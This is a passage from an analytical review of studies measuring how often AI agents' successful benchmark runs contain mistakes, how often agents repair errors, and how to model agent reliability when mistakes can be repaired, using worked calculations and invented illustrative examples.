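Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 research questions from three public benchmarks, GAIA, XBench and BrowseComp. They ran each model on every question in two scaffolds, MiroFlow and OAgent, for a total of 2,790 runs across six systems.

Their annotators marked at least one error span in 1,890 runs, or 67.7% of the total. The rate was 36.9% among successful runs and 97.3% among failed ones. These three numbers reveal how many runs succeeded. If s is the number of successes, then

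0.369s + 0.973(2,790 − s) = 1,890,

which gives s ≈ 1,365. About half of all runs therefore succeeded, and around 504 of the successes contained an error.

The labelling rule leaves out recovered mistakes, so the 36.9% is mainly the share of successes with an unrepaired error. Wang and colleagues explain the figure partly by saying that agents can recover from local mistakes, which seems to conflict with their rule. One possible reason is that the rule excludes recovered mistakes only "by themselves", so annotators may have included some that later affected other parts of the run.

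Either way, 36.9% is a minimum for the share of successful research runs with a mistake of similar seriousness, repaired or not, since counting the repaired ones could only raise it. In these 36.9% of runs, the agent reached a correct answer but relied on a claim it had not properly established, or made some other error that affected its path to the answer. The other two annotated studies don't separate out such runs.

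Annotators marked 6.3% of spans in successful runs as errors, compared with 17.4% in failed runs. Most successful runs had one error span or none, while some failed runs had five or more.

The errors were also concentrated in certain kinds of work. Across all runs, annotators marked errors in 2.9% of the spans where the agent searched for information, 60.5% of those where it chose between candidates or settled on an answer, and 51.8% of those where it wrote up the final result. The difference is partly due to the rule, which does not count ordinary exploration as an error. A rule that counted badly chosen searches would give a higher share of flawed successes and place many of the mistakes earlier.

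### Why the failure figures differ as well

Errors separate failed runs from successful ones less clearly in other studies than the gap between 36.9% and 97.3% suggests. Rahman and colleagues flagged a mistake in only 57% of failed runs, because they allow for runs that go wrong gradually. Zhao and colleagues mark a decisive error in every failed run, so their equivalent figure is 100% by design.

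Failed runs with no labelled error may be less likely in research tasks, because the span in which an agent submits a wrong answer will usually count as finalising a mistaken judgement. The run then gets an error label almost automatically, even if the earlier work was reasonable. The annotators could also see the correct answer on screen, which would help them trace a wrong answer back to its source.

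The failure figures therefore can't serve as a common baseline for comparing agents. Mistakes were 2.6 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones in Wang and colleagues' figures and 1.9 times as common in Rahman and colleagues', but we can't tell how much of that difference came from the agents.

### What error messages in logs can count

Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Final Code*, counted errors with a program instead of human annotators. They collected 3,977 runs by eight coding agents on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that software engineers have checked. The program found Python error messages by searching the output of the agents' tools for words ending in "Error:".

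At least one error message appeared in 1,084 of the 2,168 resolved runs (50.0%) and in 49.8% of unresolved runs, so the presence of an error message barely helps predict whether a run passed. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in command-line runs, where 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs contained a visible error signal.

The number of messages is more informative than their presence.

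| Error messages in the run | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4% |
| 1–2 | 58.6% |
| 3–5 | 54.9% |
| 6–10 | 52.1% |
| 11–15 | 37.2% |
| 16–20 | 28.0% |
| More than 20 | 22.6% |

Runs with a few errors do slightly better than runs with none, perhaps because an agent that executes its code sees more errors and also catches more faults. Results fall steeply after ten errors, but this doesn't prove that errors cause failure, since a difficult issue could produce both.

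An error message doesn't always indicate a mistake by the agent. Coding agents often start by reproducing the reported bug, and if the bug crashes the program, a successful reproduction produces an error message. Chen and colleagues describe no filter for these cases. Their most common message, with 1,053 occurrences, reports a missing module, which may only mean that nobody had installed a package in the agent's environment. A faulty edit that still runs produces no error message, so this method would miss the time-zone error in the calendar example.

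The method counts some things that aren't mistakes and misses some that are, so the true share of successful runs with a mistake could be higher or lower than its 50% estimate. The estimate falls between the annotated figures of 30% and 71%, but this isn't evidence that it is right.

The share also varies by agent, from 21% of W&B Programmer's resolved runs to 66% of Devlo's. A low share doesn't necessarily mean a better agent. W&B Programmer resolved the most issues of the eight agents, but CodeShell, which had the second-lowest share at 29%, resolved the fewest. The count partly reflects how often an agent runs its code, since an agent that rarely does so will produce few error messages however good its edits are.

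Chen and colleagues used logs to check whether each distinct error line appeared again in the same run. About 14% of missing-module errors recurred, compared with 58% of database-rule violations reported by Django, a web framework. An error that doesn't recur may have been repaired, but the agent may instead have stopped running the code that produced it.

This kind of count is most useful for tracking one agent over time on the same tasks and in the same scaffold. It takes little effort and follows the same rule every time, so a sudden rise is a good reason to read some of the runs. It can't replace annotation for estimating how many successful runs contain a mistake.

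### Passing by luck is a narrower category

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) assessed the quality of the whole process in 2,614 OpenHands runs on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On the 47 tasks suitable for its method, it classed 10.7% of passing runs as "Lucky Passes", meaning that the agent reached a correct outcome through a weak process. Two patterns made up 68.0% of these, namely trial and error, which the paper calls brute-force convergence, and incomplete implementation.

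The 10.7% measures lucky passes, so it isn't a lower estimate of the share of successes with a mistake. An agent that makes a faulty edit, understands why a test failed and corrects the edit has made a mistake, but it may have followed a sensible process. An agent with an incomplete implementation may pass without repairing anything, because the tests don't cover the missing part. A lucky pass is more worrying than a typical repaired mistake, because a small change to the task or the tests might have turned it into a failure.

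The rate varied from 0.5% to 23.2% across the eight models that Sahoo and colleagues tested, and the models ranked differently by run quality than by pass rate. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular model. The same is probably true of the pooled figures from the annotated studies, where systems with more successful runs have more influence on the total.

### The figures side by side

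The table gives the shares of successful and failed runs that meet each study's criterion. The single-domain rows come from the same corpus as the row above them.

| Study | Runs | Models | What counts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,794 command-line | Seven, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Any problematic step | 71% | 100%, by design |
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 2,518 | See the next three rows | A wrong decision that changes something and leads away from a solution | About 30% | 57% |
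| Command line only | 1,851 | Five, all also used by Zhao and colleagues | Same | 23% | 57% |
| Software only | 565 | Same five | Same | 44% | 50% |
| Science only | 102 | Eight, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | 4% | 72% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,790 research | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An error that affects the path to the answer, leaving out recovered mistakes | 36.9% | 97.3% |
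| Chen and colleagues | 3,977 software | Eight agents, some built on o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A Python error message in the log | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| Sahoo and colleagues | 2,614 software | Eight | A weak process overall | 10.7% | Does not apply |

The annotated runs come almost entirely from models released in 2025. Newer models appear only among the 102 science runs, which include about two successful runs with a mistake, too few to support any conclusion about those models. The agents in the log study are older and were submitted between October 2024 and January 2025.

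It is hard to predict how the shares would change with stronger models, because any of three effects could dominate. Making fewer mistakes lowers the share of successful runs that contain one, while repairing more of them raises it, as the command-line calculation showed. People also tend to give stronger agents longer and harder tasks.

Anyone who needs the figure for a current agent should label a random sample of that agent's own successful runs. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus e around an expected share p, the sample needs about

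n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

runs. With p at 50%, which is the most demanding case, that means 96 runs for a margin of 10 percentage points and about 385 for a margin of 5. The formula assumes independent runs, so the sample should cover as many different tasks as possible. A hundred runs on a hundred tasks will give a more reliable estimate than a hundred runs on ten.

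## How often a mistake is repaired, and why that is a different number

Zhao and colleagues found a mistake in 71% of successful command-line runs, but in the same data only about 27% of the runs with a mistake passed. The percentages differ because they have different denominators. About 433 runs contained a mistake and passed, which is 71% of the 610 runs that passed and 27% of the 1,617 runs with a mistake.

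The 71% is the chance that a run that passed contains a mistake. The 27% is closer to what a supervisor needs when deciding whether to let an agent continue after a mistake. Neither percentage is the share of mistakes that agents repair.

### The pass rate after a mistake

Let M mean that a run contains at least one labelled mistake, and S that it passes. The share of successes with a mistake is P(M | S), the probability of a mistake given success. The pass rate after a mistake is P(S | M), which reverses the condition. Bayes' rule connects them:

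P(S | M) = P(M | S) × P(S) / P(M).

In words, the pass rate after a mistake equals the share of successes with a mistake, multiplied by the overall pass rate and divided by the share of all runs that contain a mistake. In the command-line data, 34.0% of runs passed. About 90.1% contained a mistake, because Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to every failed run. The result is

0.71 × 0.340 / 0.901 ≈ 0.27.

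Some of those decisive errors were outside obstacles, but leaving out the 9.4% of failures that began with one raises the rate only to about 29%.

The 30.5% that Rahman and colleagues report is also a pass rate after a mistake, but it is close to the 27% partly by chance. It combines a 72% rate for software runs with a 19% rate for a much larger number of command-line runs, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different overall rate. The 19% is a better comparison for the 27%, since both describe command-line work.

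Two differences in labelling affect that comparison in opposite directions. Rahman and colleagues count only serious mistakes, which should lower the pass rate. But they found no single mistake to blame in about 43% of failed command-line runs, and leaving those runs out raises the rate. If each of those runs had contained a labelled mistake, the pass rate would have been about 12% instead of 19%.

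Measuring how much a mistake hurts an agent's chances requires comparing pass rates for runs with and without one. The data from Zhao and colleagues don't allow this comparison because, by design, every run without a labelled mistake passed. In the counts from Rahman and colleagues, software runs without a flagged mistake passed roughly three-quarters of the time, barely more than the 72% for runs with one. Command-line runs passed about 52% of the time without a flagged mistake and 19% of the time with one. The command-line gap probably overstates the harm, since difficult tasks tend to produce both more mistakes and more failures. Even so, a serious mistake seems to reduce a command-line agent's chance of passing far more than a software agent's.

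### Longer tasks can raise one figure and lower the other

The share of successes with a mistake can rise sharply without any change in an agent's ability to repair mistakes. Suppose an agent repairs half of its mistakes, and a run passes only if the agent repairs every mistake in it. The agent attempts 1,000 short tasks and makes one mistake in 20% of them, then attempts 1,000 long tasks and makes mistakes in 80% of them. The table shows the results if each flawed long run contains one mistake, and if each contains two with independent chances of repair.

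| Invented example | Runs with a mistake | Of those, passed | Runs without a mistake, all passed | Share of successes with a mistake | Pass rate after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 200 | 100 | 800 | 11% | 50% |
| Long tasks, one mistake per flawed run | 800 | 400 | 200 | 67% | 50% |
| Long tasks, two mistakes per flawed run | 800 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 25% |

The agent repairs half of its mistakes in every row. With two mistakes per flawed run, the share of successes with a mistake rises from 11% to 50%, while the pass rate after a mistake falls from 50% to 25%. Only the tasks have become longer, but someone who followed only the share might think the agent had become better at recovering. It is therefore safe to compare the share between two agents only on the same tasks, and even then the comparison should include the pass rate after a mistake.

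### Repairs on desktop and web tasks

The pass rate after a mistake doesn't measure how often agents repair mistakes, because a run can pass with a mistake still in place or fail after a repair. Duan and colleagues measured repairs directly in ReInBench, their dataset of 1,259 runs. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors in those runs, or 51.7%.

Most of the runs (986) come from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as editing spreadsheets and moving information between applications. Agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 produced these runs and repaired 659 of their 1,202 errors (54.8%). The other 273 runs come from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. An agent built on GPT-5 produced them and repaired 66 of its 201 errors (32.8%).

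This difference doesn't show that web errors are harder to repair. The web runs used a different model and scaffold, and annotators may have missed some web repairs because the logs had no screenshots.

Repairs were usually quick. The median time from the start of an error to its repair was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents tended to recognise an error after about one step, and in desktop runs where this recognition was visible, they repaired 73.3% of errors within two more steps. A few repairs took far longer, up to 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks.

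The medians cover only the errors that agents did repair, so they make waiting look more promising than it is. A supervisor who sees a new error doesn't know whether the agent will ever repair it. Agents repaired only 54.8% of desktop errors, so they had repaired half of all desktop errors only after making about 91% of their eventual repairs (0.5 / 0.548), well beyond the two-step median. On web tasks, they repaired fewer than half of the errors.

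### How repairs relate to finishing the task

In the 727 ReInBench runs with an error, agents completed the task far more often when they had repaired every error. Duan and colleagues also report that agents repaired an average of 71.9% of the errors in successful runs and 37.8% in failed ones.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many runs fall into each group, assuming that agents repaired half of the errors, on average, in the partly repaired runs.

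| Errors repaired | Completion rate | Estimated runs | Estimated completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.0% | 290 | 174 |
| Some | 18.0% | 150 | 27 |
| None | 20.6% | 290 | 60 |

On these estimates, agents completed about 36% of the runs that contained an error. Changing the assumed average from half to 40% or 60% changes the figure by less than a percentage point. That is somewhat higher than the 27% and 30.5% from the other studies, but the tasks and labelling rules also differ.

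The estimates also distinguish runs that succeeded after a repair from runs that succeeded despite an unrepaired mistake. Agents repaired every error in about two-thirds of the successful runs that contained one, and none in 20% to 25% of them. If command-line runs followed the same pattern, agents would have repaired all their mistakes in only about two-thirds of the runs counted in the 71%. There is no direct evidence that they did, and desktop applications and command lines give agents very different feedback.

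Duan and colleagues conclude that repairs can help agents complete tasks. This is plausible, but the gap between 60.0% and 20.6% doesn't measure how much repairs help. Easy tasks probably lead to more repairs and more completions. The two measures also overlap. If an agent saves the wrong file and stops, the same event counts as both an unrepaired error and a failed task. To measure the benefit of a repair, researchers would need to compare attempts that continue from the same error, some with the repair and some without it.

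### Low repair rates in a small model

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) reports much lower repair rates for Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about 8 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn tests whether a model can call software functions correctly over several turns of a conversation. In τ²-Bench, the model helps a simulated customer while following a company's rules.

| Measure | BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn | τ²-Bench | Combined |
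|---|---|---|---|
| Runs containing an error | 79.38% | 96.04% | 83.68% |
| Steps that were errors | 16.27% | 28.74% | 19.49% |
| Erroneous steps later repaired | 19.18% | 17.48% | 18.74% |
| Runs with an error in which the model repaired every error | 17.95% | 3.37% | 14.19% |

The model repaired erroneous steps at nearly the same rate on both benchmarks, but it was about five times as likely to repair every error in a BFCL run as in a τ²-Bench run. Erroneous steps were more common on τ²-Bench, and each additional error makes a complete repair less likely. If repairs were independent and occurred at the τ²-Bench rate of 17.48%, a run with two errors would have about a 3% chance of both being repaired.

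The 18.74% isn't directly comparable with the 51.7% from Duan and colleagues. The models differ, and Li and Cai count steps while Duan and colleagues count error events. If an agent repairs a one-step error but never repairs another that lasts five steps, it has repaired half of its error events but only one-sixth of its erroneous steps.

A model judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, made these judgments under deliberately strict instructions to count an error as repaired only if the agent took corrective action and the record showed that the action worked. Li and Cai repeated each evaluation three times and averaged the results, which reduces random variation but can't remove a consistent bias.

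The model's success rate on τ²-Bench suggests that many of the unrepaired errors didn't prevent success. Only 4.0% of runs had no error and another 3.2% had every error repaired, yet Qwen3-8B succeeded on 33.6% of tasks in the main evaluation. If the runs given to the judge succeeded at a similar rate, at least 26% of all runs, or nearly four-fifths of the successes, contained an unrepaired error. Either the benchmark's checks miss many real errors or the judge flags many that don't matter. Either way, the 3.37% is a poor guide to how many tasks the model can still complete after making an error.

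The same paper shows that an agent can make fewer errors without becoming better at repairing them. Reinforce++, a general reinforcement-learning method, reduced Qwen3-8B's errors but left its repair rates largely unchanged. ReflectPO adds practice at recovering from points where earlier attempts went wrong. The share of erroneous steps repaired was 2.49 percentage points higher with ReflectPO than with Reinforce++, and the rate of complete repair was 2.70 points higher. These gains are small, but they suggest that repair should be measured separately during training.

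Another recovery rate measures how often an agent recovers after departing from the route a human took through the task. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that one web agent recovered from about 36% of these deviations, and another, which planned the whole task in advance, from 31%. Their task success rates were 38.41% and 36.29%. The paper takes the similarity between the recovery and success rates as a sign that recovery and completion tend to go together, but two pairs of averages can't show that they occurred in the same runs. A deviation also isn't necessarily a mistake, since a different route may work just as well.

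### Whether successful agents respond more to error signals

Zhao and colleagues argue that recovery depends less on whether an agent receives an error signal than on whether it acts on one. Visible signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed runs. Since only 74% of successful runs contained a signal, the 92% must refer only to runs that had one, and the 37% presumably does too.

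The comparison gives agents in failed runs less time to respond. Zhao and colleagues count responses only "before recovery becomes impossible", a point they call lock-in, after which no correction succeeded. Successful runs never reach lock-in, so a response at any time counts.

In failed runs, the median lock-in came at about step 12, and the median first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. These medians don't show the order of events within each run, but they suggest that the warning often came too late for a response to help. In 39.1% of failed runs, lock-in came at the decisive error, so no later response to that error could have helped, although the agent might have responded to an earlier signal.

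The late warnings could account for much of the gap. Suppose that of every 100 failed runs with a signal, only 40 had one before lock-in, and the agent responded in 37 of those 40. The reported rate would be 37%, even though agents responded in 92.5% of the runs where they had a chance, about the same as in successful runs. The real number of failed runs with an early signal may be higher, so agents in failed runs may still have been less responsive, but the difference between 92% and 37% isn't enough to show that they were.

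A fairer test would select runs by error signal instead of by outcome, and give every agent the same amount of time to respond. For every run with an error signal at around step 10, an annotator who doesn't know how the run ended could record whether the agent changed course within the next three steps. The analyst would then compare the pass rates of agents that did and agents that didn't, on the same tasks.

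It would also help to record whether the agent's response made sense. Zhao and colleagues found that in 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of the time after lock-in trying to repair the wrong problem. Those agents had reacted to evidence of trouble but misdiagnosed it.

### Whether a long recovery is a bad sign

Recoveries lasted a median of 5 steps in successful runs and 12 in failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that continuing rarely helps once a recovery has lasted longer than a typical successful one, and they recommend limiting the effort spent on recovery. But the two medians measure different things. The first measures how many steps the agent took to get back on a working path. The agent never gets back on one in a failed run, so the second depends partly on when it gives up or reaches its step limit.

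The mistakes in successful runs also tend to be easier to repair. Suppose an agent makes 100 easy mistakes that each take three steps to repair and 100 hard ones that each take 15. It repairs 90 of the easy mistakes and 10 of the hard ones. If each mistake occurs in its own run and a run passes only after a repair, then 90% of the mistakes in successful runs are easy and 90% of those in failed runs are hard. Recoveries in the successful runs will be much shorter than the ones the failed runs needed, even though the same agent produced all the runs.

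The 5-step median is a poor choice for a time limit because about half of successful recoveries take at least that long. Stopping every recovery after five steps could cut off many that would have worked. To set a limit, a supervisor needs to know how often an agent that is still stuck after five, 10 or 20 steps goes on to pass. If only 2% of agents still stuck after 20 steps go on to pass, stopping makes sense, but if 30% do, it may be worth letting them continue.

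### Whether one repair helps with the next

An agent that has repaired a mistake keeps a record of the repair, and might use it when it makes a similar mistake later in the run. To look for this effect, Duan and colleagues paired each repaired error with every error that began after its repair in the same run. Of the 613 pairs, 200 had two errors of the same type and 413 had errors of different types. For example, typing into the wrong field twice would make a same-type pair, and typing into the wrong field and later using the wrong file path would make a different-type pair.

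After repairing one error, agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type and 47.5% of pairs where the types differed. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the earlier repair. However, some types of error are easier to repair than others, which could also explain the gap, because an earlier repair is evidence that errors of that type are easy to repair.

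This alone could produce a gap of about the same size. Suppose half of all errors belong to types that agents repair 85% of the time, and the other half to types that they repair 15% of the time. Agents learn nothing from earlier repairs. Of the errors they repair, 85% will then be from the easy types. The chance of repairing a later error of the same type is

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745,

or 74.5%. For a later error whose type is unrelated to the first, the chance is 50%. These invented rates come close to the 76.0% and 47.5% in the data without any learning.

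The pairing method also gives some runs much more weight than others. Since a recurring error counts as new after each confirmed repair, an agent that makes and repairs the same error five times contributes 10 same-type pairs, with the later error repaired in all of them. An agent that repairs an error once, then makes it again and never fixes it, contributes only one pair. A few runs with recurring errors could raise the 76.0% considerably. Those runs would also be odd evidence of learning, since the agent kept making a mistake it had already repaired.

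The timing results have a similar problem. In same-type pairs where agents repaired both errors, the later repair took no more steps than the earlier one 79.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% in different-type pairs. "No more steps" includes ties, which should be common when most repairs take only a few steps. If both repairs took the same number of steps in 60% of same-type pairs, and the later repair was equally likely to be faster or slower in the rest, the figure would be 80% without any learning. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty between error types may contribute to the timing results.

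A better comparison would use errors of the same type. If agents learn from a repair, they should repair a second wrong-field error, for example, more often than other agents repair their first one on similar tasks. Each run should contribute only one comparison, so that a run with a recurring error can't dominate the result.

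## How to model error rates when mistakes can be repaired

A per-step error model predicts how often an agent will complete a task from its chance of going wrong at each step. The simplest version assumes that every step has the same chance p of going right, that steps don't affect one another, and that a single wrong step ruins the run. The chance of success over N steps is then

success = p^N.

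Under this model, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right drops below a 50% chance of success at 69 steps, and one that gets 95% right does so at 14. The model can work if p is the probability that a step avoids a run-ending mistake. If p is the probability that a step has no mistake at all, the model treats repaired mistakes as fatal and predicts far too many failures.

### Arguments from compounding errors

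In talks from 2023 onwards, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this formula to argue against language models that write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. The argument assumes that errors are independent and that a wrong answer can't be corrected later. An agent can recover from a mistake by undoing an edit after a test fails, so the argument doesn't apply to agents unless it accounts for repair.

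*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) makes a narrower claim, based on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had tested agents on 170 software, security, reasoning and machine-learning tasks and recorded how long people needed for them. Ord found that a constant hazard rate explained the results roughly as well as the curve METR had fitted. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the run hasn't failed yet. If it is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord measured task length by the time a person would need, so his model doesn't directly apply to agent steps.

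Ord described the pattern as roughly true of these tasks and left open whether it holds elsewhere. He also took it as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The inference about recovery is weak, because an agent that makes ten mistakes an hour and repairs nine can have the same constant hazard rate as an agent that makes one and repairs none.

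### Separate mistakes from fatal mistakes

Let m be the chance of a mistake at each step and f the chance that a mistake is fatal, meaning that the run never recovers from it. If both are constant and mistakes are independent,

success = (1 − mf)^N.

An agent that makes a mistake at 5% of steps has a 17% chance of completing 35 steps if every mistake is fatal, and an 84% chance if only one in ten is fatal.

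An experiment with faulty hardware shows how much f can vary between kinds of mistakes. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) examined runs in which a fault had corrupted the model's output during a task with several turns. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, 11.3% of these runs contained a "token storm", in which the model repeated one token until it reached its output limit, and 11.0% contained a malformed tool call. The agent completed the task in none of the runs with a token storm, but in 24.4% of those with a malformed call. Because hardware faults caused these errors, we can infer little from these percentages about ordinary mistakes, but the difference in completion rates shows why a model of agent reliability may need a separate f for each kind of error.

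The command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues labelled allow a rough estimate of both rates. Agents passed 34% of all runs, but only about 10% of all runs passed without an observable mistake. The 1,794 runs contain just over 63,000 steps, or about 35 each. Solving p^N for the chance of going wrong at each step gives

1 − 0.340^(1/35) ≈ 0.030 for fatal mistakes,

1 − 0.099^(1/35) ≈ 0.064 for all mistakes.

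On these figures, the agents made a mistake at 6.4% of steps, and a little under half of those mistakes (3.0% of steps) were fatal. If every mistake had been fatal, the expected pass rate would have been 10%, less than a third of the actual rate.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and the data contradict some of them.

This calculation treats every run as 35 steps long. Failed runs averaged 42 steps, so successful ones averaged only about 22. Using 22 steps raises the two rates to 4.8% and 10.0% but hardly changes their ratio. Choosing the number of steps, N, is difficult because mistakes make runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The number of steps a task requires is a better N for predicting success on a new task, but analysts usually know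 only how many steps the agents took.

The pooled estimate also assumes that every task is equally difficult. Suppose agents pass half of the tasks 60% of the time and the other half 8% of the time. The average pass rate is 34%, as in the data, but the rates of fatal mistakes are 1.4% and 7.0% per step. Their average is 4.2%, compared with the 3.0% estimated from the pooled pass rate. When difficulty varies, the pooled estimate is therefore lower than the average rate across tasks.

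Finally, the calculation assumes that every failure results from a labelled mistake, which is true of Zhao and colleagues' data by design. It gives an impossible result for Rahman and colleagues' command-line runs, which averaged 33 steps. Agents passed about 37% of these runs, which implies a fatal mistake at 3.0% of steps. About 55% of the runs had no flagged mistake, which implies a mistake of any kind at only 1.8% of steps. Fatal mistakes can't be more common than all mistakes combined. The rates conflict because many runs failed without a flagged mistake, and those failures count towards the first rate but not the second.

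### Mistakes come in streaks

The 1.8% is also much lower than the error rates Rahman and colleagues measured directly from their step labels. In command-line runs, the next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. In software runs, the rates were 3.0% and 40.4%. If steps were independent, the two rates would be the same within each type of run.

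A Markov chain is a simple way to include this dependence. It assumes that the chance of each possible next state depends only on the current state, so here a step's chance of being wrong depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. If s is the chance that a wrong step follows a wrong step, a streak of exactly L wrong steps has probability s^(L − 1) × (1 − s), and the average streak has

1 / (1 − s)

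steps. That is 1.7 steps for software runs and 2.4 for command-line runs. Since flawed runs contained an average of about 2.8 and 7.5 wrong steps, a typical flawed software run had one or two separate streaks, and a typical flawed command-line run had about three.

The chain gets the total number of wrong steps about right. With a chance a of a mistake after a correct step, the long-run share of wrong steps is

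a / (a + 1 − s),

or 4.8% for software and 11.2% for command-line work, close to the 4.3% and 10.9% that annotators marked. But the chain is wrong about which runs contain them. If every run followed these rates, about 57% of 28-step software runs and 83% of 33-step command-line runs would contain a mistake. The real shares are 46% and 45%. Variation in run length accounts for part of the difference, because short runs often end before the agent makes any mistake. The rest suggests that some runs are much more error-prone than others.

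#### Easy and hard runs

Differences between runs can produce streaks of wrong steps even if one wrong step has no effect on the next. Suppose 90% of all steps belong to easy runs, in which each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and 10% belong to hard runs, in which each has a 50% chance, with steps independent within each run. In the pooled data, a step is wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one, nearly 12 times as often. This is because a wrong step probably comes from a hard run, where the next step is more likely to be wrong.

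In the real data, the corresponding ratios are 13.7 for software runs and 10.9 for command-line runs. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next far more likely. Some of the effect is surely real, since an agent that accepts a false belief will often act on it more than once, but pooling exaggerates it. A simple check is to shuffle the step labels within each run and recalculate the ratio. Shuffling keeps the number of mistakes in each run but destroys their order, so if the ratio is still above 1, the excess comes from differences between runs. Comparing repeated runs by the same model on the same task would remove more of these differences.

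Two model judges also labeled each mistake as either fresh or a consequence of an earlier one. By the main judge's labels, the share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. This fits the idea that agents' earlier mistakes lead to later ones, but some decline is inevitable because the first mistake in a run is always fresh.

#### When a failed attempt affects the next

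A failed attempt can influence later ones because it stays in the model's context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that must make T tool calls in a row and starts again if any fails. Each call has an error rate ε₀ on the first attempt and a higher rate ε₁ on later attempts. The chance of completing an attempt is therefore (1 − ε₀)^T for the first and (1 − ε₁)^T for each later one.

For example, suppose a task takes 20 calls, and the error rate per call is 2% on the first attempt and 5% on the second. The agent has a 67% chance of success on the first attempt, a 36% chance on the second, and a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. If the second attempt were as good as the first, that last figure would be 89%. In this model, failed attempts do harm, but in practice their error messages might also help the agent. If they mostly do harm, clearing the history before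 a retry should improve the odds.

#### A correct step after a mistake isn't a repair

Treating the end of a streak as a repair overstates how well agents recover. In the Markov chain, 93% of command-line streaks end within five steps, but agents passed only 19% of the command-line runs in which they made a mistake.

Annotators judge each step on its own, so a step can be correct while an earlier mistake remains unrepaired. The agent that built a website in the wrong directory could have written every page properly, and an annotator might have marked each of those steps correct. Rahman and colleagues found that about 84% of failed software and command-line runs ended on a step labelled correct.

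### A model with a state for unrepaired mistakes

A better model tracks the state of the whole run instead of whether the latest step was correct. A run is clean if no unrepaired mistake affects it, contaminated if one does but the agent could still repair it, and failed if recovery is no longer possible. The table gives invented probabilities of moving between these states at each step.

| Current state | Next: clean | Next: contaminated | Next: failed |
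|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Contaminated | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A contaminated run eventually becomes clean again or fails. The chance that it fails is 0.05 / (0.40 + 0.05), or one in nine. The agent makes a mistake after 20 clean steps on average and then spends about 2.2 steps in the contaminated state. Since it takes an average of nine mistakes to lose a run, the average run lasts

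9 × (20 + 2.2) ≈ 200 steps

before failing.

The half-life takes a little more algebra. Let e be the chance of entering the contaminated state, r the chance of repair and l the chance of loss. After the first few steps, the share of runs that haven't failed shrinks by a nearly constant factor at each step,

λ = [2 − e − r − l + √((r + l − e)² + 4er)] / 2,

and the half-life is ln(0.5) / ln(λ). With the rates in the table, λ is 0.99495 and the half-life is about 137 steps. If every error were fatal, the half-life would be 13.5 steps. The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in both cases, so repair alone makes the tenfold difference.

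The model also has a nearly constant hazard rate, even though the agent repairs eight out of nine mistakes. So even if Ord's constant hazard rate had held exactly, it wouldn't have shown that agents were bad at recovering.

In the model, about 10% of the runs that haven't failed are contaminated at any moment. If a run ends in that state, whether it passes depends on whether the outcome check detects the remaining mistake. The comparison below counts every run that hasn't failed as a success, including the contaminated ones.

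### Different agents can have the same pass rate

In this model, two agents can reach nearly the same pass rate in different ways. Agent A has the rates in the table above. Agent B makes far fewer mistakes than Agent A but rarely repairs them.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake on a clean step | 5% | 1.1% |
| Chance of repair on a contaminated step | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of loss on a contaminated step | 5% | 5% |
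| Runs that succeed over 100 steps | 61% | 62% |
| Successful runs that contain a mistake | 99% | 47% |
| Runs that succeed if the chance of repair halves | 44% | 55% |

The agents' pass rates differ by one percentage point, but Agent A's successful runs are twice as likely to include a mistake. The last row shows what could happen if both agents moved to an environment with less informative error messages. Agent A's pass rate would fall by 17 points and Agent B's by 7, because Agent A depends more on repair. A developer would also want to improve them differently, since Agent A has more to gain from making fewer mistakes, while Agent B could benefit a great deal from better repair.

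The mistake, repair and loss rates can't be estimated from a pass rate alone, because many combinations of the three produce the same pass rate. Estimating them requires error events labelled with a beginning and an outcome, like those Duan and colleagues recorded. The mistake rate is the number of new error events divided by the number of clean steps. The repair and loss rates are the numbers of repairs and losses, each divided by the number of contaminated steps.

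### Check whether the rates are constant

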